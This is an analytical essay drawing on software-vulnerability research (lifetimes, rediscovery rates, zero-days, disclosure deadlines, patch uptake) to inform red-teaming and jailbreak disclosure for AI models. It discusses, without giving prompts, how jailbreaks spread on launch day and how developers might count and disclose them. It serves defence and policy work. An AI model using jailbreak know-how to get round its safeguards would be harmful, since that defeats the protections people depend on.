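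OpenBSD's developers extensively audited their code and repaired many vulnerabilities shortly before the study period. That audit is the closest equivalent in these records to a thorough red-teaming campaign, and it missed at least 87 flaws. Ozment and Schechter estimate that about a third of the flaws in version 2.3 were still undiscovered after another seven and a half years of public scrutiny. Their estimate is rough and uses a logarithmic model, in which discovery keeps slowing but the total found has no upper limit, much as in the 1/t theory of Brady and colleagues.

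Ozment and Schechter point to Rescorla's data and methods to explain why he missed a decline that they found. ICAT, his data source, often left old versions off its lists, which made flaws seem newer than they were, whereas OpenBSD's version history gave exact dates. They also tried seven statistical models to his two, and required a model both to fit past data and to forecast well. But the missing versions cannot explain the disagreement on their own, because, as Rescorla pointed out, they make a decline look steeper.

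The length of the records probably matters more. In OpenBSD, the decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year, and Rescorla had about three years of data for FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0. He had nearly seven years for Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, so for those two the difference may come from the programs themselves or from how hard people were searching them. Rescorla's result is best read as a failure to detect a decline, since a slow one could have been missed. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had predicted faster depletion in OpenBSD, but Ozment later added a note that a larger data set showed depletion starting later and running more slowly.

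More recent data point to a slow decline in vulnerabilities. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser, for a total of 1,893 vulnerabilities. The number of vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell in both. But new code was not consistently safer than old code, so the improvement came from fixing existing code. The latest releases also appear to have fewer vulnerabilities than they do, because people have had less time to search them.

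None of these researchers could measure how much effort people spent searching for flaws, so a fall in reports could mean fewer flaws or fewer people looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This could be because more people get more done or because more flaws draw in more people.

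AI developers will probably benefit less than OpenBSD did from depletion, in which fixing flaws leaves fewer to find. At least 61% of the code in the last version Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed since the first, so a repair made in 1999 still helped in 2005. Training a new model or retraining an old one can change behaviour on any prompt, including those testers have already tried, so they then have to repeat some of their search.

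### How long a flaw survives

The largest study of flaw lifetimes is *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* by Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022). They gathered 5,914 CVEs from 11 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Chromium, the code base behind Google's Chrome browser. For most of these, they used the history of the lines changed by the fix to estimate when the flaw was introduced. When they tested this method on 1,171 flaws whose origins were already known, it was reliable for averages but not for single flaws.

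The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was 1,078 days. The mean differed widely between projects. It was 758 days in Chromium and 3,169 days in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Shi and colleagues found shorter medians, 477 days for OpenBSD and 308 days for Firefox, partly because they dated each flaw from the newest line involved. Using the oldest line would have lengthened many of the lifetimes.

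The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so a flaw that has been in the code for five years is about as likely to be found next month as one added yesterday. With a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, the chance of discovery is about 2% in any month and 22% in any year. Six weeks of ordinary scrutiny would uncover about 3% of the flaws that people eventually find. Red teamers search much more intensively, so the 3% figure does not predict what they would find in a model. But to find half of such flaws in six weeks, they would have to find them about 25 times as fast as the people who search open-source software.

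An exponential curve does not quite fit the theory of Brady and colleagues, in which flaws range from very common to extremely rare. Such a mixture should produce more very long lifetimes than an exponential curve allows. The conflict may not be real, because no flaw can be older than its project, and a flaw that nobody has found has no recorded lifetime. These limits also mean that all of these averages are probably too low.

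Better tools have not clearly shortened the time that flaws stay hidden. Fuzzers, which are especially good at exposing memory-handling mistakes, came into wide use on open-source software around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the lifetimes of such flaws in Linux to rise briefly, as fuzzers turned up old ones, and then to fall, but they saw no difference between memory flaws and others. Across all projects, the average age of the flaws that developers fixed rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it less likely that this rise came from developers clearing an old backlog faster than they were adding to it, because that would have changed the shape of the distribution, which stayed the same. Their data end in 2020, before AI systems began to find vulnerabilities in large numbers.

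Developers often withdraw a hosted model within a year or two, before half of the flaws in a typical open-source project would have surfaced. Withdrawal helps only with weaknesses that the next model does not share, and it does not help with open-weight models, because copies stay in use.

### Whether two people find the same flaw

When a researcher finds a flaw and the vendor fixes it, the fix prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw. The value of each discovery therefore depends on the rediscovery rate, which is how often a second party independently finds the same flaw.

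Rescorla put this into a formula. Announcing a flaw, even with a patch, leads to attacks on people who have not installed the patch, and these attacks do damage C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, the flaw does no damage unless an attacker rediscovers it, which happens with probability p. The attacker then uses it secretly, doing damage C_priv, until someone notices and announces the flaw, which leads to damage C_pub as well. Announcing is better only if p × (C_priv + C_pub) is greater than C_pub. If secret and public attacks do equal damage, p must be above 50%. If secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, p must be above 91%.

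Rescorla thought that p was small because he saw so little depletion. If a program has a vast number of flaws and people find them in no particular order, two people will rarely find the same one. In a mailing-list discussion that shared the paper's title, *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), a critic disputed this premise, replying that in his experience the bugs he found were the ones that others were likely to find. Rescorla conceded that the question was open and had not been studied enough.

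Two studies estimated how often different people independently find the same vulnerability. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) examined about 200 vulnerabilities that had no public fix when private researchers built attacks on them. Others independently discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of them a year, a percentage that Ablon (2017), presenting the work, called the "collision rate". *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities have at least two independent finders within a year.

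The two teams counted different things. The flaws in RAND's sample belonged to people who profited from keeping them secret, so they had every reason to prefer flaws that others would overlook. According to RAND's summary of the work, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), labour explains little of the price of such an attack, compared with its inherent value and the lack of supply. RAND also counted a collision only when the second finder made the flaw public, which left out rivals who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr, Schneier and Morris looked at flaws that people had reported to vendors, in products that many researchers search at once, often with the same tools and for the same rewards, so their sample was bound to contain more duplicates. RAND's rate is the better guide to flaws that take unusual skill to find, and the rate from Herr, Schneier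 and Morris is the better guide to flaws that many searchers could find.

The gap matters more over time. If the rates held steady, others would publicly disclose about a quarter of RAND's flaws within five years. At 15% to 20% a year, the share would be 56% to 67%. Fixing a flaw therefore protects people much more when many people are looking for it than when only a few specialists could find it.

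Rescorla's case against disclosure is weaker for hosted models. He noted in passing that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it. The developer of a hosted model can do this by changing its safeguards for every user at once, so attackers have no patch to study and no user is left exposed by failing to install one. C_pub then falls close to zero, and the repair is worthwhile even if attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaw. His case is stronger for open-weight models, because a public warning tells attackers about a weakness that the developer cannot repair.

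Developers can also use rediscovery to estimate how much their testers have missed. Suppose two red teams work separately on the same model and each finds 20 jailbreak techniques, 4 of which are found by both. The second team has then found a fifth of the first team's techniques. If its 20 techniques are also a fifth of all those that exist, there are about 100, of which the two teams have found 36. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy techniques first, which inflates the overlap. The estimate works only if the teams count techniques in the same way and do not share notes.

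### The quiet period after a release

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that new software releases often have a quiet period, which it calls a honeymoon, even though they still have all their easy flaws. The study covered 700 releases of 38 popular programs, and more than 30,000 vulnerabilities for which someone had demonstrated a practical attack. The median time from a release to the disclosure of its first such vulnerability was 110 days.

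Clark and colleagues counted a honeymoon when the wait for a release's first vulnerability was longer than the wait between the first and the second. This was true of 62% of releases. If people found flaws at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer about half the time, so the effect is real but modest. It is also sensitive to how already-public flaws are treated. About a fifth of the first flaws were already public when the new version came out. When the researchers took those cases into account, the median first wait fell from 110 days to 83, and the typical first wait was no longer than the second.

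Clark and colleagues attribute the honeymoon, the time before a release's first vulnerability is found, to attackers needing time to learn a system. Of these first vulnerabilities, 77% also affected earlier versions, so people had already missed them at least once and they were not the easiest to find. Relative to the wait between the first and second vulnerabilities, the honeymoon was much shorter when the first was inherited from older code than when it was new. Clark and colleagues conclude that reusing old code, which programmers usually consider safer, lets attackers reuse what they know.

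A newly released model seems to get no quiet period. People often claim to have a jailbreak within days of a launch, although that impression comes from individual cases, not a count across hundreds of releases. Clark and colleagues' explanation would lead us to expect this, because an attacker who has spent a year talking to one chatbot already knows how to talk to the next and can try every old jailbreak on the first day. A developer should therefore have staff ready to respond on launch day. Software vendors more often had a few months before an attack, though they could never safely rely on that.

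### Attacks before anyone announces the flaw

All the discovery dates so far come from people who reported the flaws they found, which attackers do not do. A vulnerability that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix is called a zero-day, and the victims seldom know how they were attacked.

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used old download records to find attacks that began before the vulnerabilities they exploited were public. Symantec, an antivirus company, had recorded the programs that 11 million computers had downloaded since February 2008, whether or not anyone considered them harmful at the time. The researchers identified malicious files that exploited vulnerabilities disclosed since then and searched the records for those files. If a file appeared before the vulnerability's disclosure, somebody had been using it in secret. Bilge and Dumitras treated public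 disclosure, not the release of a patch, as the end of the secret period.

They found 18 such vulnerabilities, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The secret period lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a mean of 312 days and a median of about eight months. In 15 of the 18 cases, the attackers had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, which helps explain why the attacks went unnoticed.

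The method probably undercounts attacks and underestimates how long they lasted. It missed 24 of the 31 zero-day vulnerabilities that Symantec's analysts identified in the same years, because it could not detect attacks that used web pages, ordinary documents, or files that changed with each copy. Attacks that began before February 2008 also look shorter than they were.

After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, so Rescorla's C_pub is large. But some of the increase may come from how attacks were measured. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus alerts afterwards, and an antivirus program is much more likely to detect an attack once it has a signature for it.

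The developer of a hosted model is better placed than a software vendor to repeat this exercise, because every attack on the model passes through the developer's servers. If the developer keeps records of conversations, it can search them for a new jailbreak on the day someone reports it, and learn who used it and for how long. The developer has no such records for an open-weight model running on someone else's machine.

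### How soon attackers strike

Security companies publish figures for time-to-exploit, the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to the first observed attack. The figure is negative when the attack comes first. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, put the mean at 63 days in 2018. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that it had fallen to an estimated −7 days by 2025, and takes this to mean that attacks now routinely begin before a patch exists.

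Figures from the firm VulnCheck are less alarming. VulnCheck keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws that someone has seen attackers use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a separate, shorter list. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 KEVs in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23.43% of them on or before the day the CVE was published, down from 28.93% in 2025. The median time from publication to the first evidence of attack was 80 days, down from 120. New KEVs amounted to only 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same six months.

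These figures can all be true, even though they seem to contradict one another, because they describe different sets of flaws in different ways. One puts attacks a week before the patch, another puts them nearly three months after publication, and a third shows that they hardly ever happen.

| Figure | Which flaws it covers | Starting point | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of −7 days (Kutscher) | Flaws that attackers used in break-ins Mandiant investigated | Release of the patch | A few long secret campaigns can pull the mean below zero |
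| 23.43% attacked by publication day (Garrity) | 495 flaws newly known to be exploited | Publication of the CVE | It leaves out every flaw that nobody is known to have attacked |
| Median of 80 days (Garrity) | The same 495 flaws | Publication of the CVE | It depends on how many old flaws attackers take up in the period |
| 1.4% (Garrity) | New KEVs compared with all new CVEs | None | Many of the attacked flaws were published in earlier years |

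Mandiant's average is a mean, which a single extreme case can move a long way. If one flaw were attacked 200 days before its patch and four others 10, 30, 45 and 80 days after theirs, the mean would be −7 days, but the median would be 30 days and four of the five attacks would have come after the patch. Bilge and Dumitras's findings make a secret campaign of 200 days plausible. Mandiant's clients are also unusual, because they are organisations that called in specialists after a serious break-in, and Kutscher discusses the −7 days in connection with spies who target network equipment.

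The full edition of Garrity's report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), shows the spread around the median. Of the 495 flaws, 116 had evidence of attack by publication day, 75 more within a month, and another 156 within a year. The remaining 148 were more than a year old when the first evidence appeared, and 55 of those were more than four years old. No single number describes this spread well, because defenders have no time to respond to about a quarter of the flaws and more than a year for nearly a third.

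The fall in the median delay from 120 days to 80 does not prove that attackers have become faster. The number of CVEs published rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, so a larger share of the flaws available to attackers were new. That makes more of the attacked flaws new too, which lowers the median delay even if attackers work no faster. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in Garrity's comparison figures for 2024 and 2025. If attackers had sped up much, that number should have grown.

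All of these figures, apart from the 1.4%, describe only flaws that attackers used. VulnCheck's 495 KEVs and the 1.4% ratio imply that about 35,000 CVEs came out in the period. Attackers had exploited 116 flaws by publication day, so the same data put the rate at almost a quarter of KEVs or about one in 300 of all new CVEs. The smaller figure will rise somewhat as people uncover more attacks.

Which attacks get recorded also depends on who is looking. On its own decoy machines, VulnCheck saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. A third of the 495 were in website management systems, many of them in add-ons for WordPress. Garrity attributes much of the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to companies that began assigning CVE numbers to flaws in such add-ons on a large scale. Mandiant and VulnCheck both sell protection against the attacks they count, so they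 gain from alarming numbers, although Garrity mostly argues against alarm. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could work out the order of events from public records in only a few cases, and in about one in six of those, evidence of attack came before evidence of a patch.

AI systems now find many vulnerabilities, and Garrity concludes that attackers are no more likely to exploit these than others. He matched 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery against VulnCheck's list and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.2%. The similarity to the overall 1.4% is also partly a coincidence, because that figure compares attacks on flaws of all ages with the CVEs of a single half-year. Most of the AI-found flaws are recent, and many attacks come more than a year after publication, so more of these flaws may yet be exploited.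 Many others are not public, as only 126 of the more than 23,000 findings in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had become published CVEs.

The delays in these records are a poor guide to how long an AI developer has to respond. After a software flaw becomes public, an attacker usually has to work out how to exploit it, write a program that does it reliably, and find machines that are still vulnerable. A published jailbreak is already a working attack that anyone with an account can paste in, so its first use can come within a few minutes of disclosure.

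The low share of flaws that attackers ever use is more relevant to models, and more encouraging. Software defenders cannot fix everything at once, and they do better by starting with the few flaws that attackers already use. An AI developer with thousands of reported jailbreaks faces the same choice, and for a hosted model it can see in its records which ones people are using. The share of jailbreaks that see some use will probably be higher than 1.4%, because trying one takes an attacker almost no effort, even if few lead to serious harm.

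## Observation: what disclosure deadlines and patches achieve

Whoever finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, and when. A vendor told privately may be slow to release a patch, but telling everyone lets attackers start before a patch exists. Researchers have tried to measure both effects since the early 2000s, and their evidence moderately supports telling the vendor first and setting a deadline for public disclosure. Even a prompt patch often leaves most people unprotected for weeks, because many owners are slow to install it.

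### Three policies and the case for each

The main argument for a finder keeping a flaw secret is Rescorla's formula, under which announcing a flaw that no attacker would have found only does harm.

Supporters of full disclosure publish the details of a vulnerability at once, whether or not a patch exists. They argue that publicity forces the vendor to act and lets users take precautions in the meantime, such as switching off the affected feature. Critics reply that disclosure before a patch leaves users defenceless until the patch arrives.

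Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed delay, called the embargo. Vendors used to effectively choose the length of the embargo, but many finders now set a deadline in advance and publish when it expires, even if there is no patch.

The case for a deadline is that a vendor under no pressure will tend to wait longer to release a patch than its customers would like, because the vendor pays for writing and testing it while attacks mostly hurt the customers. Publicity shifts some of the harm back to the vendor. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) cites evidence that software companies lose market value when someone announces a flaw in their products. It also cites a 2004 theoretical paper that concluded that neither secrecy nor instant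 publication is best for society, and that a regulator could hurry vendors by shortening the time before disclosure.

### Whether disclosure makes vendors faster

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested the claim about vendors in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, a website that published reports of flaws. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any one day while a flaw was private, half of its patches would take more than 34 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 5%, half would arrive within 14 days.

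Finders do not choose at random which flaws to publish, so some of this difference may come from the flaws themselves. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, drew survival curves from the team's data and presented them as evidence against the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. Simple curves cannot separate the effect of publicity from other differences between public and private flaws. The 2010 study's statistical model was meant to do that. Still, the effect depends so much on the method of analysis that it is less certain than the figure of two and a half suggests.

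Publishing a working attack may add little pressure. Kenna Security, a firm that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, analysed 473 exploited vulnerabilities with the Cyentia Institute. According to a press release on TMCnet (2020), publishing attack code before a patch was available did not make companies treat the problem as urgent. If so, someone who finds a flaw can get most of the benefit of publicity without giving attackers working code.

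### Whether disclosure brings more attacks

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang start with an attacker who can make a limited number of attempts, k. The attacker can expect kn(1 − θ) successes, where n is the share of machines with the flaw and θ is the share of those machines that have been patched. Suppose the attacker can try 10,000 machines, a fifth of which have the flaw. With no patching, the attacker can expect 2,000 break-ins. If developing the attack costs as much as 1,500 break-ins would earn, attacking stops being worthwhile once owners have patched a quarter of the flawed machines.

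But attackers can also use the patch to find the flaw. If that cuts the cost of developing an attack to the value of 500 break-ins, attacking is profitable until three quarters of the owners have patched. The cost falls as soon as the patch comes out, while θ rises slowly, so a patch can increase attacks for a while. Estimating the size and duration of that increase requires data.

Arora and colleagues collected their data with 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. The honeypots recorded traffic in nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers chose 328 vulnerabilities at random and counted the attacks on each while it was secret, public without a patch, or patched. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities.

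| Method | Effect of publishing a secret flaw (attacks per machine per day) | Effect of patching a flaw that is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes from one period to the next | 0.74 more | 0.48 fewer |
| Regression that compares each flaw with itself over time | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |
| Regression that also allows for time since publication and patching | More, then a gradual decline | About 31 fewer |

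The results of all three methods suggest that publishing a flaw brings more attacks, but they differ on whether patching a public flaw reduces attacks. The figure of 31 is hard to believe because the honeypots recorded less than one attack per flaw per day on average. Arora and colleagues prefer the third method, which accounts for how attacks change over time.

Even the increase after publication rests on little evidence. The 0.74 figure is the average of eight comparisons. The first three, all ending in January 2003, were 2.58, 1.66 and 1.87, each with a standard error of about 2. The other five averaged roughly zero. The largest value came mostly from a fall in attacks on secret flaws rather than a rise in attacks on public ones.

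The time to the first attack averaged 16 days when a patch accompanied publication and 40 days when there was no patch, which is the clearest sign that attackers learn from patches. The honeypots recorded only attempts, not damage, and probably picked up too many crude attacks and too few sophisticated ones.

A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more targets. According to a summary from Temple University, it did not change the total number of attacks but moved them earlier in the flaw's life. Owners who patch slowly therefore face more attacks while they are still unprotected.

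AI developers should expect a stronger effect than these studies found, because a published jailbreak is already a working attack.

### Project Zero's ninety days

The best-known disclosure deadline is that of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including those of other companies. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade (Google Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took over six months, and some never came.

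Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* now gives a vendor 90 days to patch a flaw. If the vendor releases a patch in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that users can install the patch first. Otherwise it publishes on day 90, unless the vendor commits to releasing a patch within a 14-day grace period. If the vendor releases the patch in that period, the team publishes by day 120. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the policy cuts the 90 days to 7 and the grace period to 3.

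Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85%) within 90 days. They fixed another 238 (12%) during the grace period, and the team published the remaining 60 without a patch. These late fixes suggest that vendors often work to the deadline and would use more time if they had it. The figures cover only reports marked "New" or "Fixed", so they seem to exclude flaws that vendors declined to fix, which the team publishes under another label.

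A high rate of compliance does not prove that the deadline made vendors faster, because nobody knows how quickly they would have fixed the same flaws without one. Project Zero reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled how regularly it issued security updates. But Project Zero chose these two examples, and vendors had other reasons to improve during that period. The team also acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports first, at the expense of reports without deadlines. Some of the gain therefore comes from vendors reordering their queues, and would disappear if every finder set the same deadline.

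Project Zero argues that publishing the few unfixed flaws does little to help attackers, because its reports usually describe one step of an attack that needs several, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another way in. The argument is plausible for the operating systems and browsers it studies, but not for jailbreaks.

In July 2025, the team began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that the aim was to shorten what he calls the upstream patch gap. A company that makes a component, such as a graphics driver, may have a fix ready long before the phone makers that use the component pass it on. Those phone makers can learn from an early announcement that they should expect a fix.

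Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that by 3 November 2026, vendors had fixed 57 of the flaws reported in 2026, in a median of 42 days. Three of the 57 took more than 90 days, all within the grace period. Another six flaws had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Google's example suggests that even a company that believes in deadlines can lack the capacity to meet them. The trial was also supposed to make it easier to follow a fix to a user's device, but the tracker gives the date of the first protected device for only 11 of the 57.

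### Paying outsiders to search

A disclosure deadline governs what happens after somebody finds a flaw, while a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, affects how many people look for them and whom they tell. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of bounty payments for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Outsiders' reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities listed in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

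Each programme cost less than $200,000 a year, which would have paid for only one or two full-time security engineers. Finifter and colleagues concluded that the bounties compared favourably with hiring. But these figures exclude the cost of having staff check the reports, including useless ones, and this work has since become the main problem for some software projects.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) found in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* that a researcher could expect to discover only a limited number of flaws in any one bounty programme, however long they searched. This fits Brady and colleagues' argument that a new tester quickly finds bugs in software that earlier testers had come to consider reliable. The chance of finding a flaw fell with time since the programme's launch, in proportion to 1/t^0.4, so the rate of discovery in a programme ten times as old was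 about 40% as high. Part of the fall came from researchers leaving for newer programmes.

This favours AI developers with a fixed red-teaming budget hiring new testers over extending existing testers' contracts. It also means that when a small team runs out of ideas, that is little evidence of what a crowd would find after release.

### How many owners install the patch

Researchers describe patch uptake with a survival curve, which shows the share of machines still unpatched after each day. Suppose ten of a company's machines have a flaw. The company patches two on day 10, scraps an unpatched one on day 15, patches two more on day 20, and still has five unpatched when the study ends on day 60.

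The curve falls to 80% on day 10. The scrapped machine then drops out of the count, which leaves seven, and the company patches two of those on day 20. The curve falls to 80% × 5/7, or about 57%, and stays there. It never reaches 50%, so the median time to patch is more than 60 days. Counting only the four patched machines would give a median of 15 days.

In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015) measured patching on 8.4 million computers over five years, covering 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular programs, such as browsers and document readers. By the time a working attack appeared, the median share of vulnerable computers already patched was at most 14%. Programs that update themselves did better.

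They also found 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. The two patches for a flaw came out up to 118 days apart, with a median gap of 11 days, and many computers had the patch for one program but not the other. During that gap, attackers can learn about the flaw from the first patch and exploit it in the second program. AI companies face a similar problem when one of them publishes a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model.

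Large organisations have recently become slower to fully fix security flaws. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* gives the main figures from the 2026 edition of the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on security breaches. The more than 13,000 organisations covered fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

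These two figures must describe different sets of flaws. If organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, a survival curve for all of them would still be at 74%, too high to give a median. The 43 days presumably covers only completed repairs, like the 15 days in the example above. The typical exploited flaw therefore stays open somewhere in the organisation for longer than 43 days.

Security teams may have fixed as many listed flaws as before, even though the share fixed fell from 38% to 26%. The median number of listed flaws that an organisation had to fix rose from 11 to 16, and 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about 4.2. This is only a rough check, because it multiplies a median by an overall share.

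Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) adds that in nearly every product category, more than half of the affected machines remained unfixed, and development tools did worst. Tenable supplied data to Verizon and sells products for managing such flaws, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Even so, patching is clearly far slower than CISA wants. According to Garrity, CISA's latest guidance recommends patching within three days in the most dangerous cases.

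Slow uptake of patches matters most for open-weight models and least for hosted ones. It also affects companies that keep using an old version of a hosted model because their products depend on it.

### When discovery outruns repair

Suppose the maintainers of a program can fix at most 10 flaws a month, and finders start sending them 20. The backlog grows by 10 a month, so each month adds another month to the wait for a fix. After three months, no new report will be fixed within a 90-day deadline. The deadline then determines only when the public learns of the unfixed flaws.

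Project Glasswing has come close to this situation. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to give companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model so they could find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some findings to open-source projects itself and lists them on a public ledger. Garrity notes that by the middle of the year, only 126 of Anthropic's more than 23,000 findings had become published CVEs, and more than 150 findings had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's own policy without any update to the ledger.

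The gap between findings and fixes then widened. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November. Much of the delay comes before any maintainer sees a report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which the company had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand. The most recent totals come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

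| Stage | Number | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings on the ledger | 37,966 | 2 November 2026 | VulnCheck |
| Candidates checked by people | About 6,000 | Early October 2026 | Anthropic |
| Flaws in the disclosure programme | 5,087, in 680 projects | End of November 2026 | EconoTimes |
| CVEs credited to Anthropic | 442 | 9 November 2026 | VulnCheck |
| Fixes marked on the ledger | 217 | 2 November 2026 | VulnCheck |
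| Flaws confirmed as patched | 629 | End of November 2026 | EconoTimes |

The patch rate depends on which findings are counted. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all the findings on the ledger, while the 629 confirmed patches are 12% of the flaws in the disclosure programme, which leaves about seven in eight without a confirmed patch. The 12% figure is a fairer measure of how maintainers are coping, because they cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The ledger also seems to be out of date, since VulnCheck found more than twice as many CVEs credited to Anthropic as the ledger had fixes. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

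More than 1,600 findings on the ledger were duplicates by November, up from two in September. Garrity had warned that other people would find and fix the same flaws after too long a delay. If that explains most of the duplicates, about 4% of the findings had a second finder within months, which is further evidence that keeping a flaw private does not stop others from finding it. However, some duplicates may be the same flaw recorded twice.

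*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded to its shortage of checkers by letting projects opt in to reports that no person has reviewed. This speeds up reporting but moves the checking to the maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 such reports. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. One project is a small sample, but the share confirmed is far below the 94.2% of findings that Anthropic's ledger lists as genuine.

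Anthropic also said that it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The comparison with 629 is loose, because an internal "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability in a public project. But the difference is what we would expect if repair is fastest when the finder also controls the code. An AI developer that red-teams its own hosted model has that control, although it may still find weaknesses faster than it can retrain the model.

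The policy scholar Melissa Hathaway has called for governments and vendors to coordinate large-scale patching and invest in automated repair. The abstract of her article appears in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026). Automated repair would address the shortage directly, but someone would still have to test and install the patches.

An embargo can also fail before the patch is ready for everyone. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access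 to their sites. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

Project Zero refuses by default to share its reports with third parties, partly because of the risk of leaks. This protects the embargo but leaves those parties less time to prepare. Vendors therefore should not count on having the full 90 days, and they need an emergency measure they can use from the day a report arrives, such as switching off a feature.

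### Deadlines when the fix is slow or partial

A deadline works best on a vendor that could have acted sooner, and does much less when the vendor lacks staff or does not know how to fix the problem. Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027. Of the 57 fixed flaws on Project Zero's 2026 tracker, vendors fixed only 19 within 30 days, and many of those vendors were large companies. They had a 90-day deadline and might have moved faster under a shorter one, but volunteers with a backlog have less room to speed up. A finder who sends hundreds of reports to one small project could reasonably stagger them or supply patches before holding the project to a date.

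Even Project Zero makes exceptions when a repair is unusually hard. It had extended the deadline for 10 of 2,103 flaws, and the longest extension, 216 days, was for Spectre and the related processor flaw Meltdown. Exceptions can remain rare in software because most flaws have a definite fix, but they would be common for model weaknesses, since developers can often block a reported technique quickly but may never remove the type of weakness behind it. A developer given a single deadline for "the fix" could either claim success after blocking one phrasing or miss the date every time.

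Two deadlines would suit a jailbreak report better than one. The developer would have a few days to stop the reported technique, and longer to show that rewordings of it fail too. The finder could announce early that a report exists, as Project Zero does, and describe the type of weakness at the later deadline while withholding prompts that still work. This would keep much of the pressure on the developer and reduce the main harm from publishing on schedule, which is greater for a jailbreak than for one step of a software attack.

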